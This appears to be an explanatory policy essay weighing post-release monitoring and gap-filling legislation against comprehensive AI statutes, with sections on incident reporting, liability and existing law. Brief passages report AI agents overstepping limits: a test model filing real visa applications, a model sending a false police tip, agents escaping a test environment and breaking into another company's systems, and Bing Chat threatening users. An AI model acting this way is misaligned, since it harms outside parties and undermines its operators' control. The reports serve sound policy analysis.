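# Should regulators monitor AI after release and add new laws only where gaps appear?

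## What would it mean to monitor AI after release and legislate only for gaps?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now screen job applicants, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on the internet with little supervision, and governments disagree about how to regulate them. One option is a comprehensive AI statute, a single law that sets duties for AI systems across sectors, such as the AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024. Another is the incremental approach, in which a government lets companies release AI systems under existing laws on negligence, discrimination and consumer protection, watches for failures, and adds a narrow rule only where someone has shown that those laws fall short.

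The idea predates modern AI. The American judge Frank Easterbrook warned against inventing a separate body of law for each new technology, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig refined the point by showing where targeted adjustments make sense. IAPP's *No new acronyms required*, a 2026 essay for privacy professionals, recommends applying established legal doctrine to AI, with "carefully scoped add-ons where gaps are undeniable." American think tanks have made a similar case to legislators. AEI's *The best AI law may be one that already exists*, from early 2025, advised states to make sure that consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI, and to fill any gaps. CEI's *Rules for Robots* (2024) considers regulation necessary where current law is inadequate and the market failure is substantial.

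Others think this is too little. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue that many Americans do not trust AI and that only swift action by Congress can restore that trust. State legislators, meanwhile, considered more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*. The bills cover harms as different as faked images and biased hiring software, so Curl and Rozenshtein think it a mistake to expect one omnibus "AI" bill to deal with them all.

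### The basic terms

An *ex ante* rule is a duty that a company must meet before it releases or uses a product. An example would be a requirement to test, before a model's public release, whether it can help build biological weapons. An *ex post* rule is a duty, penalty or liability that applies once a product is in use or has done harm. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, requires online platforms, once notified, to remove sexual images that someone has faked or shared without consent. Liability for negligence has features of both. As Curl and Rozenshtein point out, it compensates people after they are harmed, but the threat of having to pay also gives companies a reason to prevent harm.

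The incremental approach can go beyond ex post rules, because even a narrow law can impose duties in advance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It requires the large ones to publish safety frameworks whether or not anything has gone wrong.

*Post-market surveillance* is the systematic collection and analysis of evidence about a product's safety after release. It is active when a company searches for harm, for example by regularly checking a sample of chatbot conversations to see how often the chatbot encourages self-harm, and passive when the company waits for users or their families to complain. The EU calls the company's share of this work "post-market monitoring." Under the legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, providers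 collect and review experience from use so that they can spot any need for immediate correction. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, explain why testing before release is not enough. Risks depend on how people use a system and what they connect it to, and combining a model with other tools can extend its abilities in ways that no test predicted.

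An *incident* is an event in which a system's use or malfunction led to harm, as when a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants because of their names. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines the term more fully. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) includes direct and indirect harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents are "serious," and in practice each law sets its own threshold. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a pharmacist catches an AI system's tenfold dosing error before the patient takes the drug. The OECD classes such events as "AI hazards."

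These definitions affect what gets recorded. In 2026 a model that the AI company Anthropic was testing could not load a practice copy of a US government form, so it found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Because there was no obvious harm to anyone, the OECD's wording would probably make this a hazard rather than a full incident. Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, use a different test in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Under their test, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its own toward a goal, takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not outsiders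 are affected. As Hoefer suggests, the visa applications look like a full incident by that test.

A *legal gap* is a harm that existing law does not cover, may not cover, or covers without a usable remedy. AI imitations of a singer's voice exposed one gap, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act addressed it by extending artists' publicity rights to AI-generated voices. Gaps are harder to see when the law covers a harm but provides no usable remedy. For example, a biased system may cost many thousands of people a small sum each, so the total loss is serious but no single victim has enough reason to sue.

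### Two choices and four combinations

The proposal to monitor and then legislate for gaps combines two decisions that a government can make separately: whether to require companies to monitor their AI systems or report incidents, and whether to legislate broadly or narrowly.

| | No AI-specific duty to monitor or report | Duty to monitor or report |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing law plus narrow rules** | United Kingdom; US federal government | California; Illinois; New York (from 2027) |
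| **Comprehensive AI statute** | Possible in principle: a statute with pre-release duties only | European Union |

The UK has no general AI law to place obligations on companies, but it does monitor the technology. Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government's AI Security Institute tests models both before and after release. In the US, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in September, in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, that no single federal law targets the developers of highly capable AI and that they have no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behavior to the public.

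LawAI, a legal research institute, lists three state laws that go further by requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Other lists of jurisdictions that require incident reporting differ. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) named only the EU, California and New York as of May 2026, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) had already included China alongside the EU in July 2025.

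The EU's comprehensive AI Act also requires monitoring, so supporting monitoring doesn't commit someone to either approach. The disagreement is about what monitoring is for. Article 72 of the Act, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime and evaluate whether it still complies with the Act's other requirements. Under the incremental approach, the same data would help a government decide whether it needs new requirements at all. That approach therefore depends more on good data, because if monitoring fails, lawmakers see no gap and leave existing law as it is, whereas in the EU the pre-release duties would remain.

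### The steps from a harm to an enforced rule

After a harm occurs, the incremental approach requires someone to notice and report it, a regulator to trace the cause, someone to identify a gap in the law, a legislature or agency to pass a rule, and an authority to enforce it. If any of these steps fails, no new rule will protect anyone.

Problems that appear after release are hard to notice. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from a public database, covering 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. The true share of problems detected internally is probably higher, since companies can find and fix problems that never become public, but a government that learns about AI from the public record is relying mostly on outsiders.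 Companies that do monitor their models may also detect problems late. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

A company that notices a problem may have good reasons not to report it. A candid report sets out what failed and when the engineers knew, and Hoefer observes that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Legal thresholds also exclude some incidents from mandatory reporting. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), California officials said the event fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, while OpenAI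 did notify the EU authorities. Under-reporting, the share of real incidents that never reach the reporting system, therefore depends partly on how legislators draft the duty to report.

The next step is to find the cause. Transport regulators have investigative boards that look for root causes and turn their findings into safety measures, and CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes a similar board for AI. The cause is harder to establish when the alleged harm is psychological, because many things affect a person's mental health and often only the platform controls the data on how that person used the product.

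Trends are no easier to interpret than single cases. Mengesha and colleagues show that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report, how widely people use the system, and how often each use does harm. Suppose reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm double in a year. The chatbots may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or press coverage may have prompted more people to report. To tell these apart, a regulator needs to know how much the system is used, and for most AI harms companies do not publish that figure.

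Even a well-understood harm does not prove that the law has a gap, because the conduct may already be illegal. In that case, the remedy is to enforce existing law, and a new statute adds little. Sometimes the remedy is to clarify an existing law, as California did when it amended its consumer privacy act to make clear that it covers personal information in an AI system's output.

Once a gap is found, legislators still have to fill it. The UK's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but Rough reports that the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. Courts may also block a law after it passes. Federal courts blocked Hawaii and California laws against deceptive AI-generated election material because the laws might chill protected speech such as parody.

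The length of the sequence matters because each of the six steps after the harm can fail. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about 53% of the time. At 80% per step, it would succeed about 26% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and in real cases some steps can be replaced or skipped. A newspaper investigation can stand in for an official report, and legislators sometimes act on a scandal without waiting for a regulator to explain it. The sequence also needs to succeed only once for each type of harm, so a government has many chances to learn from a common harm. With a rare and very large harm, it might have only one chance, after the damage is done.

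### Three versions of "monitor first"

People who recommend watching AI before legislating can mean quite different things.

The lightest version is to wait without any special monitoring. Existing law applies, and the government hears about problems through the press, complaints and lawsuits. This requires no new agency and no new paperwork for companies. Its weakest steps are noticing and reporting, because outsiders have to find the harm, and Stein and colleagues note that civil society groups usually lack access to the industry information they would need.

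A second possibility is mandatory monitoring, in which companies must tell the government what is happening but the existing rules on what they may do stay the same. Stein and colleagues cite as a precedent the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office compel businesses to submit specific data. They regard voluntary cooperation as lighter and more flexible, but it depends on goodwill, and the companies that volunteer the most may not be typical. Compulsion often needs legislation, which poses a small difficulty for a strict policy of legislating only for gaps, because the monitoring duty is itself a new law and must come before the evidence it will produce. LawAI answers that there is already a gap in knowledge, because companies understand the technology and its risks far better than governments do and may be reluctant to disclose serious events unless the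 law requires it.

The state laws in the table come closest to this version, but their scope is narrow. Mengesha and colleagues describe the California and New York laws as applying to only a handful of developers, and only to catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so neither law would cover a faulty hiring tool.

Finally, monitoring can be one part of a comprehensive statute, as in the EU. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the main purposes of incident reports are to warn authorities early about harmful patterns and to hold providers accountable. A supporter of the incremental approach could accept both purposes and still object to the statute's other duties. Whether monitoring is used alone or alongside other rules matters when people cite other industries as proof that it works. The US Food and Drug Administration,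 one of the models that Stein and colleagues offer, can add warnings to a drug or withdraw it after release, but it also decides beforehand whether the drug may be sold. Its record therefore supports monitoring combined with prior approval much more directly than monitoring as a replacement for prior approval.

In the autumn of 2026, the US federal government began to move from waiting toward monitoring. A White House task force declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defense official in charge of designing a disclosure process. The guidance that followed from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

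## When is it better to wait for evidence before making rules?

A government that waits for evidence before regulating AI can write better-informed rules, but people may suffer harm in the meantime. Scholars of technology and law have argued about this trade-off for decades, and many current arguments about AI are versions of theirs.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the technology's harms are obvious, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

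*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded gasoline. Today the harms are easy to see, but how people design and use cars is very hard to change.

The dilemma does not by itself favor early or late regulation. Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he recommended "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer options with low fixed costs, and keep monitoring well-established technologies. A government following this advice would regulate in small steps,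 much as the incremental approach recommends. But it would also try to stop people from becoming too dependent on any one technology, which may mean acting before anyone has proved a harm.

Croy objects that correcting mistakes costs money and requires knowing which mistakes to look for. Nobody in 1908 had the foresight or the equipment to monitor air pollution from cars. Regulators therefore have to make some predictions, but they often can. The effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the gasoline car had been in 1908. AI seems to be a mixed case. Regulators can look for fraud and biased hiring because people did both long before AI, but they have much less idea what to look for when millions of AI agents interact.

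### The value of keeping the option to regulate

In finance, a "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. This right is valuable when the future is uncertain and the investment is hard to reverse. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001) applied the idea to legislation in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*. A legislature cannot recover the resources it spent making a law that turns out to be useless, so it may gain by waiting until it knows more.

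In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that an AI regulator who holds back can still act later, with better information, so any assessment of a new rule should count the loss of that flexibility against it. Rinehart is responding to the common complaint that technology is running ahead of the law.

Early AI rules could rest on wrong predictions, and their mistakes could spread widely. Leicht warns in *A Moving Target* that major AI laws depend on a forecast, made at one moment, of where the technology is heading, and that such forecasts are unreliable. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Legislators meant to cover only the very largest models, but many others have passed the threshold or soon will. Mistakes can also spread, as when California's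 flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and led manufacturers to use flame retardants that may be toxic. An article published by the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) adds that AI has uses in so many industries that a regulatory error could affect the whole economy, though it acknowledges that this is true of too little regulation as well as too much.

The people who recommend waiting do not all want the same thing:

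- Rinehart, who also wrote the AEI article on relying on existing law, advises state legislators there to focus on actual harms and to avoid handing lawmaking to a new agency.
- Adam Thierer, a policy analyst whom that article quotes, opposed a broad AI bill in Virginia but preferred two narrower ones. One would have created programs against AI fraud, and the other would have required labels on AI-generated content.
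- Dickinson and Frazier want judge-made common law to be the default, with narrow, temporary statutes where truly new risks appear.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, and they oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control.

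Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends partly on how quickly AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades," which would give governments time to learn. A review in Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

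Some supporters of waiting would also stop others from acting. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) welcomed a proposal to suspend state AI laws. This fits badly with the argument from option value, because an option is worth something only if its holder can use it, and a state that found a gap during a moratorium could not fill it.

### Would liability deter harm in the meantime?

Waiting is safer if the threat of damages for negligence or other torts already makes companies careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation is the better way to control a risk.

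If companies understand a danger better than officials do, it makes sense to let them choose the precautions and pay for any damage. AI developers do know far more about their models than regulators. However, this argument works best under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that courts need to measure only the harm under strict liability, but under negligence they must also work out how much care would have been reasonable. AI developers mostly face negligence, and Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect courts to be reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities. A judge or jury would then have to decide whether a developer had tested a model properly, and might understand the question no better than a regulator would.

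The case for waiting is weaker when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. The expected damage is $10,000, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1,000 and it will probably spend too little on safety. The largest AI developers could pay for most accidents, but a small company that modifies an open model might not be able to. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that even a large developer has no financial reason to guard against the part of a catastrophe's damage that would exceed its total worth.

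The chance that nobody will sue seems to count against relying on liability for many AI harms. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Other harms, such as election interference, may leave nobody with the kind of injury that courts compensate.

Liability costs nothing to administer until someone is hurt, which is a big advantage when accidents are rare. The advantage disappears when a harm is constant and affects millions of people, because courts would have to assess each person's loss. It can then be much cheaper for an official to check compliance with a simple rule.

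For an ordinary accident, such as a delivery robot knocking down a pedestrian, these factors favor liability. The victim knows what happened, the company can probably pay, and a court can measure the injury. The same factors favor regulation for catastrophes and for small losses spread across many people. Shavell reached a similar conclusion about risks in general, and thought that major hazards to health and the environment called for direct regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), showed that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone.

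Legal scholars disagree about how to apply this to AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a supporting role. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem." Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out that courts also make mistakes. If fear of a mistaken judgment would discourage valuable activity, it can be efficient to let companies that comply with a regulation avoid lawsuits.

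### A worked example

An invented example can show what the case for waiting depends on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI product is harmful. If it is harmful, it does 10 units of harm a year until a rule stops it. The rule costs 1 unit a year, and the government is planning for the next ten years.

If the government adopts a permanent rule now, the cost is 10 units, whether or not the product is harmful. If it waits and the product proves harmless, there is no cost at all. If the product is harmful, the public suffers for the *D* years it takes to get a rule into force, and then bears the cost of the rule for the remaining years. With *p* for the probability of harm, *h* for the yearly harm, *c* for the yearly cost of the rule and *T* for the number of years, the expected cost of waiting is:

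*p* × [*hD* + *c*(*T* − *D*)]

With a two-year delay, the loss from waiting is 0.2 × (20 + 8) = 5.6 units, much less than the loss from acting now. With a five-year delay, it is 0.2 × (50 + 5) = 11 units, slightly more than the loss from acting now. The two losses are equal at a delay of about 4.4 years. The delay, *D*, has to cover every step from noticing the harm to enforcing the new rule, and medical and transport regulators have sometimes needed years just to confirm that a harm was real.

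The basic case assumes that the rule prevents all of the harm, that the government always reaches the right answer, that finding out costs nothing, and that existing law prevents none of the harm in the meantime. It also treats a cost ten years away as equal to a cost today. Changing the assumptions can change the answer:

| Expected cost | Act now | Wait 2 years | Wait 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
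| Basic case | 10 | 5.6 | 11 |
| A harmful product also causes an irreversible loss of 30 during the delay | 10 | 11.6 | 17 |
| The government repeals an early rule after 2 years if the product is harmless | 3.6 | 5.6 | 11 |
| The rule prevents only half of the harm | 20 | 13.6 | 16 |

The last row supports the case for waiting. If legislators don't yet know how to write an effective rule, acting early costs almost as much and achieves less.

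### When the harm cannot be undone

The legal scholar Noam Kolt worries about "algorithmic black swans," rare and extremely harmful events that people fail to predict, such as an AI system causing critical infrastructure to break down. Kolt doubts that the market will prevent them, because developers are racing one another and would not suffer most of the harm. Policymakers also tend to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Kolt therefore wants cost-benefit analysis to give more weight to the worst outcomes.

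A good safety record is weak evidence that a disaster won't happen. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, and that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

In the worked example, an irreversible loss of 30 adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 units to the expected loss from waiting, which makes a two-year delay worse than acting now. Any loss above 22 would have the same effect. This threshold assumes that a harmful product is certain to cause the loss during the delay. If the chance of that were one in ten, the loss would have to exceed 220. For real catastrophes, the answer depends on multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss, and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

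Some critics think this rules out acting on such risks. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, which calls estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate them. *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay from the debate over a 2024 California bill on the most powerful models, argues that public policy is expensive and that the evidence was not yet good enough to justify the cost. These are fair reasons to distrust any particular number, but leaving the loss out of the calculation amounts to assuming that its probability is zero.

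Rinehart argues that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention." Relying on detection works if a danger grows slowly enough for someone to respond, but not if the first clear sign is the catastrophe itself. Resilience seems a better answer. Hospitals and power companies that strengthen their defenses against cyberattacks will be safer whichever AI model an attacker uses, so governments can encourage this without predicting exactly what will go wrong. But the defenses have to be in place before an attack, so building resilience is a form of early action.

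Lawmakers can also act too early. Fagan and Khan modeled lawmakers facing a crisis that becomes more likely over time. They found that governments can discourage citizens from taking their own precautions by acting too early or by waiting too long.

### Which is harder to reverse, the technology or the rule?

An opinion piece from NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, accuses the AI industry of trying to delay regulation until its products are "too embedded to restrain." This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, except that in this account companies cause the delay on purpose. Banning a product is politically easy when few people use it, but once a hundred million people use it every day, their objections may matter more to legislators than the evidence of harm.

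Entrenchment can make a late rule more expensive without making it wrong to wait. In the worked example, suppose a late rule costs more than an early one because companies have to redesign systems their customers already rely on. The late rule would have to cost 3.75 units a year, nearly four times as much as the early one, before a two-year wait became worse than a permanent early rule. The bigger danger is probably that entrenchment lengthens the delay, since each extra year costs another 1.8 units.

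Dickinson and Frazier reply that laws become entrenched too. Companies reorganize around a new statute, and some come to depend on it, so even a badly designed law tends to survive.

In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that inaction is also a decision, because it shapes how society develops. They compare waiting for AI's problems to become clear with letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They accept that early rules can address the wrong danger. In the early days of steam trains, authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. But they argue that governments get more than one chance, because legislators can change a rule once they know more.

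In the worked example, waiting had the advantage in the basic case only because the early rule was permanent. If the government instead acts now, and repeals the rule after two years should the product prove harmless, the expected cost falls from 10 units to 3.6, below the 5.6 for waiting two years. The expected harm without the rule is 2 units a year and the rule costs 1 a year, so the government does better to start with the rule if it learns equally fast either way.

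However, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser themselves say that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited, even when new evidence suggests a change. In the example, the early rule is still cheaper only if its chance of repeal after two years is above about 69%. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, would make an early rule more likely to end and so remove much of the case against acting early. Dickinson and Frazier recommend such clauses for any AI statute, together with a required review of whether the law worked, but they doubt that legislators will adopt them. If they are right, the case for waiting is stronger than Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser suggest.

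### When companies cannot pay

The basic case assumed that existing law prevents none of the harm during the delay. If the threat of lawsuits prevented half of it, the total loss from a five-year wait would be 6 units instead of 11, and waiting up to ten years would be no worse than a permanent early rule. Effective liability therefore lets the government wait much longer, but not if the responsible companies can't afford to pay damages or victims can't identify them.

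Shavell describes several remedies. The law could require companies to buy liability insurance, which works well if the insurer can observe their precautions and charge careless firms more. It could require a minimum level of assets, but that would also exclude some small firms whose products are worth having. It could also tax a risky activity by its expected harm. The firm with $100,000 in assets could afford a $10,000 tax even though it could not pay $1 million in damages. These measures would make it less harmful to wait for evidence before making other rules, but only if a legislature adopted them before the harm happened.

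Supporters of waiting don't always agree about how far to trust liability. Dickinson and Frazier call the common law a versatile toolkit for AI's problems. But according to LawAI, Frazier argued in another article that relying on existing tort law for AI would be premature. If new statutes and liability should both wait, it is hard to see what would restrain a careless company in the meantime.

### How much evidence is enough?

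A government could also keep asking for more evidence indefinitely. The current dispute about this began with *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. As Casper and colleagues quote it, the article argues that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. It calls for research on AI's marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with other tools, and for a blueprint that matches possible policies to different conditions. It also supports incident reporting and monitoring, but does not specify regulators' role in either.

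Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they object that the article's milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them, and that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms, such as subtle bias, are also much harder to measure than others, and the technology industry funds much of the research.

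Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence before regulating AI with those of the tobacco industry's defenders. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence." The comparison shows that people can use such demands to delay a rule that is clearly needed, but it isn't a close match. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, whereas the evidence on catastrophic risks from AI was much thinner when Casper and colleagues were writing.

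More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two types of rule. Substantive rules restrict what companies may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules require companies to document or disclose what they do, as nutrition labelling rules do. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers, and reports on how people use a model after release. The reporting duty in California's SB 53 follows this logic.

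The two sides disagree less than it seems. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard of evidence for highly committal policies, and a duty to register a model commits a government to very little. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether governments should compel companies to provide information or rely on researchers and voluntary disclosure.

Process rules, such as required audits and disclosures, also have drawbacks. Dickinson and Frazier warn that they achieve little if the government lacks the expertise to evaluate the results. They point to the environmental impact statements required by US law, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million on average and whose benefits are poorly understood. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is far less burdensome than most substantive rules, and that leading developers have already promised to adopt some of the proposed measures.

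In the worked example, a reporting duty that cost 0.1 units a year would break even if it led to a needed rule about seven months sooner. If the reports went to an office with nobody qualified to read them, the duty would not make the rule arrive any sooner.

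## How far does existing law already reach harms from AI?

While a government waits for evidence, people have to rely on existing law, which deals with some harms from AI much better than others. Laws against false advertising have applied to AI products with little trouble, but laws against hacking are hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to.

### Telling a legal gap from a failure to enforce

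The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law about churns. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, uses the story to show that existing law often copes well with a new invention. When it doesn't, the problem usually falls under one of the first four rows in the table below. The last two rows add problems that matter a great deal for AI.

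| Problem | Example | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct needs its own rule | Cars needed traffic rules | A new law |
| Nobody is sure how the law applies | A Tennessee trial court treated frozen embryos as children, but the state's supreme court called them neither persons nor property | A court ruling or a clarifying amendment |
| A rule covers too much or too little | US disability law protected people with an impairment, but probably not healthy people with a genetic risk of one | A change to the rule's scope |
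| A rule is obsolete | An 1872 California law presumed that a husband was the father of his wife's child, long before blood tests could show otherwise | Repeal or replacement |
| Victims have no usable remedy | A job applicant never learns that software rejected the application | A right to information, or a cheaper way to complain |
| No regulator is responsible | A chatbot falls outside the online safety regulator's powers | A wider remit |

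The law has a gap, rather than a failure of enforcement, if a victim who knew all the facts and had a good lawyer would still lose, even with a well-staffed regulator. If that victim would win, the government may only need to spend more on enforcement. But if the victim could win only with information that the law gives no right to obtain, there is still a gap.

A gap in the law is not always easy to distinguish from a problem with enforcement. Bennett Moses counts a law as obsolete when technology has made it too expensive to enforce, as some people argued about copyright after the internet arrived. Discrimination law could also become too expensive to enforce if thousands of employers screen applicants with the same software but each sets it up differently.

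Uncertainty about whether existing law applies can also last long enough to leave people unprotected. In 1995 the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law said that disability law covered genetic discrimination, but the Supreme Court's later reading of the law seemed to rule this out. Congress passed a statute on genetic discrimination in 2008. That could count as a success for the incremental approach, but it came 13 years after the agency's statement.

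### Discrimination in hiring

US law has prohibited racial discrimination in hiring since 1964 and age discrimination since 1967, and neither law makes an exception for software. *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued Workday in February 2023, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

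Mobley had sued Workday, which made the software, but the employers had made the hiring decisions. The court dismissed the first version of the complaint. In 2024 it let a revised version go ahead, and Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarizes the court's reasoning. Workday was not an "employment agency," because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could be the employers' "agent," because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The court thus used the old concept of agency to resolve, at least provisionally, an uncertainty about AI.

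The case has moved slowly since then. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide collective action, although Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar at that stage was low. Workday then argued that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from "disparate impact," meaning practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had already agreed with that view, while a California district court had rejected it in 2017. This dispute is about the age law itself and would exist without AI.

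In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law, because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and Workday was trying to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions and says there is no evidence its AI scored the applicants. Workday also says the three features at issue came from two companies, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. To belong to the group, a person must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, which is hard for an applicant to know.

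After three years and nine months, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Existing law clearly covers the harm, but it has been slow to provide a remedy. A new statute banning biased AI might not be quicker, because a court would still have to choose a definition of fairness. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of them incompatible. A narrower rule requiring employers to tell applicants when software has scored them would do more to address the missing evidence.

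### False claims about AI products

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act has banned deceptive business practices since 1938. To win a case under it, the commission has to show that a company made a misleading claim that mattered to customers, which it can do without explaining how an AI model works.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In September 2024 the FTC announced a settlement, which became final in February 2025. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The case took less than five months once the agency acted, but some customers had signed up more than three years before it ended.

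The payment was small partly because of a gap in the FTC's powers unrelated to AI. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not recover consumers' money through its main route to court. The FTC has other routes, but they are slower or apply to fewer cases.

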